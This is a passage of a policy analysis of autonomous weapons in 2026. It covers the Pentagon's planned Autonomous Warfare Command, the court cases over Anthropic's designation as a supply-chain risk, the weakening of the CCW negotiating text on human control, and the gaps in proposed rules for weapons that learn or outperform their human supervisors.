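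An update could strengthen or weaken human control. In July, *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) described the lack of agreement on what an autonomous weapon is as a "critical gap". A revision that settled the definition and set some minimum for human review could strengthen control even while the military adopted the technology faster. But the order to hurry gives officials a reason to treat every review as a delay.

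On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that officials plan to choose its first commander by 7 January 2027 and to have it partly working by 1 October that year. Congress must authorise a new command of this kind, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate powers he already has if Congress does not act.

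Hegseth named the planning team Project Agincourt, after the 1415 battle in which an outnumbered English army with longbows beat French knights. The command's approved mission is to build large numbers of cheap unmanned weapons quickly and to win "the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive equipment with inexpensive drones. The mission, as Vincent quotes it, does not mention human judgement or civilians, but armies do not normally put their targeting rules in mission statements. The number of drones matters more, because if the command fields 100,000 and wants a person to review each attack, it will need far more reviewers, or far fewer attacks per reviewer, than any force has had so far. Cheap drones are attractive partly because they need few people.

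### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier on security grounds. The Next Web gives this account in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

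In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November. Both rulings can be in force at once because they concern separate designations, and neither decides whether the military may put a language model in charge of a weapon.

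The government's case is partly that voters can remove a president and courts can try an officer, but nobody elected the managers of an AI company. Pentagon officials said in February 2026 that they wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose and would not let a supplier dictate military decisions. The case is also practical, because a commander cannot make plans that depend on software its maker might alter or withdraw during a war.

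Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued the same month that today's best models are not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, though he did not rule them out permanently. Developers know their models' weaknesses well, and manufacturers of other equipment routinely state what it cannot safely do. Helicopter makers, for example, set a maximum load, and air forces do not regard that as interference in their operations.

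The tests described earlier lend some support to the argument about reliability, since even the most compliant model in *WARBENCH* missed about one legal constraint in 12. But the Pentagon's own testers could find this too, so the argument does not justify giving the company the last word. Refusing to take part in mass surveillance, by contrast, is a value judgement that no test can confirm. The company's claim there rests on its freedom to decline work it objects to.

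The security argument applies to more suppliers than the government has acted against, because any company that can update its model can change how the model behaves, including companies that never asked for restrictions. The government can reply that a supplier that has declared objections is more likely to make such a change.

Whichever side is right about the designation, a supplier's terms are a weak form of control. If one company refuses to let its model select targets, the military can buy from another, and each company knows that its refusal may only hand the contract to a rival. Suppliers therefore face the same dilemma as armies, but a statute would apply to every supplier at once.

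### Consensus at the UN talks

States negotiate on autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty to which they can add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. They have sometimes banned a weapon this way, as in a 1995 protocol that prohibits lasers designed to blind people, which armies had hardly begun to use and could easily do without. Løvold (2026) points out in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the newest of the five protocols dates from 2003, and calls the consensus practice a *de facto* veto. Løvold writes for the newsletter of Lex International, which campaigns for new treaties.

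The practice has the advantage that the states that build autonomous weapons have accepted any rule that emerges. A treaty among states that don't own such weapons would be easier to agree on but would restrain fewer weapons.

In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The experts were to write the content of a possible agreement before the parties decided whether it would bind states.

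### What the negotiating text requires

The experts' draft from December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), gives the fullest picture of what states were close to accepting. In that draft, "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to ensure that the use and effects of autonomous weapons comply with international law. States should provide it through measures such as these:

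- A responsible chain of command operates the weapon, and a person assesses the legal obligations.
- Limits on target types, duration, area and the number of attacks let those responsible anticipate and control the effects.
- The weapon cannot significantly change its own mission parameters without a person, including through real-time machine learning.
- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
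- The weapon stays within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

These measures depend mostly on limits set before the attack. Even the fourth does not guarantee a veto, because it says "and/or". A drone that nobody can recall would meet it if a timer disabled the drone after an hour. The draft also says only that states "should" take these steps, whereas it says they "must" ensure individual accountability.

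Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) raised a related objection in January. The draft asked for human control but did not prohibit weapons that lack it. A state could then field such a weapon and argue that it had broken no ban and had only failed to follow good practice.

Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* explains that the chair of the talks had also moved the draft's phrase about human judgement and control from the obligations that already exist under the law of war to the rules specific to these weapons. The move affects who is bound. Every state must already ensure human control if the law of war requires it, whereas a new rule would bind states only once they agree to an instrument that makes it binding.

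By September 2026 the draft had a longer paragraph on control. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) praised it for ensuring that only a person could change a weapon's target and mission parameters, and asked states to apply the word "human" to both "judgment" and "control". The chair had proposed "control and human judgment" instead. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece told the meeting that it preferred the earlier wording but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise control. The word order matters if one machine can supervise another, because "control" by itself could include a computer that switches off a drone. Roff and Moyes would allow that arrangement for timely intervention.

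On the last day of the September talks, American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards removed. According to 谭's account of the Washington Post's reporting, these included requirements that systems operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way, that users consider ethics, and that people review military targets identified by AI before a strike. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) also reports that the human review requirement was removed. Each country reportedly brought about ten lawyers, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the edits. The UN had switched off its cameras and observers from campaign groups had left the room, so this account relies on three people familiar with the talks and on documents the Post saw.

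These deletions did not change the law, since the text was not binding and the existing duty to verify targets remains. But the text was supposed to be the starting point for a treaty, and under the consensus rule any state can now stop the deleted words from being restored.

### From "negotiate" to "elaborate"

In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations on a protocol. Løvold (2026) reports in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* that their plan called for 25 days of talks in 2027 and a draft protocol by that year's annual meeting. The plan contained no prohibitions of its own and would have built on the experts' text as it stood after the September deletions. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then offered a slower version, with 15 days of talks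 in 2027 and another 15 in 2028.

On 29 October, 163 countries voted in a UN General Assembly committee for a resolution that called on the CCW to advance to negotiations. Five voted against it (the United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel), and nine abstained. The resolution referred only to "an instrument", which could be voluntary. Counts of support for binding rules are lower. Automated Decision Research lists 130 countries in favour of a new treaty, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count midway through the November conference. Even the lowest of these numbers is a large majority of the CCW's membership, but the CCW decides by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

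The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording of the mandate changed over the week.

| When | What the proposed mandate said | What supporters of a treaty had given up |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | The one-year deadline |
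| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" that would mostly specify and codify existing law | An emphasis on new rules |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements | The certainty of a protocol |
| About 2 a.m. on Saturday | Negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" | Any mention of binding force |
| 3.30 a.m. | "Elaborate" an instrument | Negotiation, prohibitions and restrictions |

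Russia reportedly objected to the word "negotiate" until the end, and its chief delegate said Moscow had given no instructions to agree to negotiations of any kind. Under the final decision, states are to elaborate an instrument by consensus, with a report due in 2028. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026) quotes the Guardian's summary that the result "may not carry any legal obligations".

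Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still called the outcome a "significant achievement", ABC News reported. That is generous, but the decision does leave a binding protocol possible and gives the talks a deadline to produce something. But Russia or the United States can wait until 2028 and then refuse again. The seven states have less to bargain with than in October, because they have conceded the word they cared about most.

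### Where states stand

The core of the American and Russian position is that existing law is enough, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Others answer that the law leaves gaps in accountability because it places duties on states and individuals but not on machines.

The first position, that existing law suffices, is partly right. Existing law forbade the strike on the school in Minab, and a treaty on autonomous weapons would not have covered the cruise missile that hit it. The position is less convincing on human control, because lawyers disagree about how much the law requires. States that hold it would need to say which reading of the law they mean.

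| | Preferred result | Position on human control |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Voluntary guidelines; it proposed five more years of talks | "Appropriate" judgement, which varies with the weapon and the situation |
| Russia | Open-ended discussion and voluntary guidelines | Existing law is enough |
| China | Has long expressed support for a ban on a narrow class of weapons | Its ban would apply to weapons that people cannot stop |
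| Treaty supporters | A binding protocol by a fixed date | Prohibit some weapons and restrict the rest |
| ICRC | Binding rules within a year | Prohibit unpredictable weapons and those that target people; limit the others |

In a 2018 position paper for the talks, China described the weapons that concerned it by five features: they are lethal, act without human intervention from start to finish, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Almost no useful weapon has all five, so a ban defined this way would leave armies, including China's, free to build nearly everything they want. China was not among the five countries that voted against negotiations in October.

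Supporters of a treaty mostly favor what *CCW MSP 2025 WP.5* (2025), a working paper from states ready to negotiate, calls a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some types of weapon and restrict others. They differ on the form the agreement should take. According to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026), France called for a mixture of binding and non-binding parts, and Germany for an "international instrument" that need not be a protocol. Stanciuc also cites two EU diplomats who told Politico that the United Kingdom, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules along with the United States. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also names Israel among the arms producers that opposed stronger terms.

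The ICRC has recommended since 2021 that states ban weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and ban autonomous attacks on people. In August 2026 the ICRC (2026) published a working paper on what a binding instrument should contain. Its proposed ban on autonomous attacks on people would go further than the experts' draft. Human Rights Watch asked for the same ban in September, which suggests that it did not read the draft's limit to "military objects" as protecting soldiers.

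Løvold concludes that serious supporters must now negotiate a treaty elsewhere, since the consensus rule gives opponents a veto. States did this with anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, and most countries joined those treaties, though the largest military powers did not. Such a treaty could still affect countries that stay out, for example by making their allies reluctant to host or buy the weapons. But rivalry can also drive members to leave. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the mine treaty because of the threat from Russia, which had never joined. Ukraine, which depends on drones that keep working under jamming, would have even stronger reasons to avoid a ban that Russia had rejected.

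Voluntary guidelines avoid that difficulty but do not solve the dilemma, because an army that keeps its review under a voluntary rule has little reason to expect its enemy to do the same. A binding rule is somewhat better, even without inspections, because it gives allies and courts something to enforce and forces a government that breaks it to hide the violation from its own officers.

### Do the proposals cover weapons that surpass their supervisors?

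Most of the proposals deal with weapons that work badly, and some deal with weapons that change or move too fast. Weapons that make better choices than their supervisors receive almost no attention.

| Problem | Closest rule | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can predict what the weapon will do | The December 2025 draft bans use if people cannot anticipate and limit the effects as the law requires | In September negotiators removed "predictable" and "reliable" from the text |
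| The weapon keeps learning in use | The directive requires new tests; the draft restricts changes to mission parameters | What the weapon recognises can change while its parameters stay the same |
| The weapon is too fast to supervise | Limits on area, time and number of attacks | They do not determine which target inside the area to spare |
| Nobody can explain its choices | The Senate text requires records of target-selection logic | A record of a score is not a reason for it |
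| It chooses better than its supervisor | None | No proposal says when an override does more harm than good |

On a narrow reading, the draft's rule on learning covers changes to mission parameters but not changes in how a weapon recognises its targets. Suppose a commander tells a drone to attack rocket lorries inside one square kilometre for half an hour. The drone's model keeps training, and after a week it gives high scores to any lorry with a tarpaulin. The target type, area and time limit are still as the commander set them, so no mission parameter has changed. Negotiators would have to extend the rule to target recognition to close this gap. The draft does ask states to review modifications that significantly affect target identification, but that can happen only if someone notices the modification.

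Negotiators have gone back and forth on whether to require that a weapon's effects be explainable. An earlier draft required effects to be "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using the weapon. Negotiators had deleted that requirement by January 2026, to the dismay of Human Rights Watch. Similar language was back in the draft by 1 September, when the organisation urged states to keep it. A few days later, the United States and Russia had the words "predictable" and "reliable" removed.

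A strict duty to explain would be hard to apply, because nobody can fully explain how a deep network arrives at a score. It would ban most modern recognition software, including software that helps a ship tell a missile from an airliner. The ICRC's version is more workable because it concerns the weapon's effects. Engineers can explain that a weapon will attack heavy tracked vehicles in a certain area, and mistake one tractor in 200 for a tank, without explaining each choice. That helps a commander decide whether to launch, but it is much less useful to a supervisor who has ten seconds to decide whether a particular vehicle is a tank or a tractor.

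China's fifth feature, learning that exceeds human expectations, comes closest to describing the problem of a weapon that outperforms people. But China's definition covers only weapons that also cannot be stopped and kill indiscriminately. It would exclude a weapon that learned to spare civilians better than any officer could, no matter how little its supervisors understood it.

Under the American texts, testers check whether a weapon functions "as anticipated" by its designers and commanders, so one that unexpectedly chooses a less harmful target has, strictly speaking, failed. Nothing in the directive, the Senate draft or the UN text requires testers to compare the machine alone, a competent team alone and the two together. Without that comparison, a government cannot know whether the human override it has promised to keep prevents wrongful strikes or adds to them, and it has no agreed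 evidence to answer a general who wants to remove the override.
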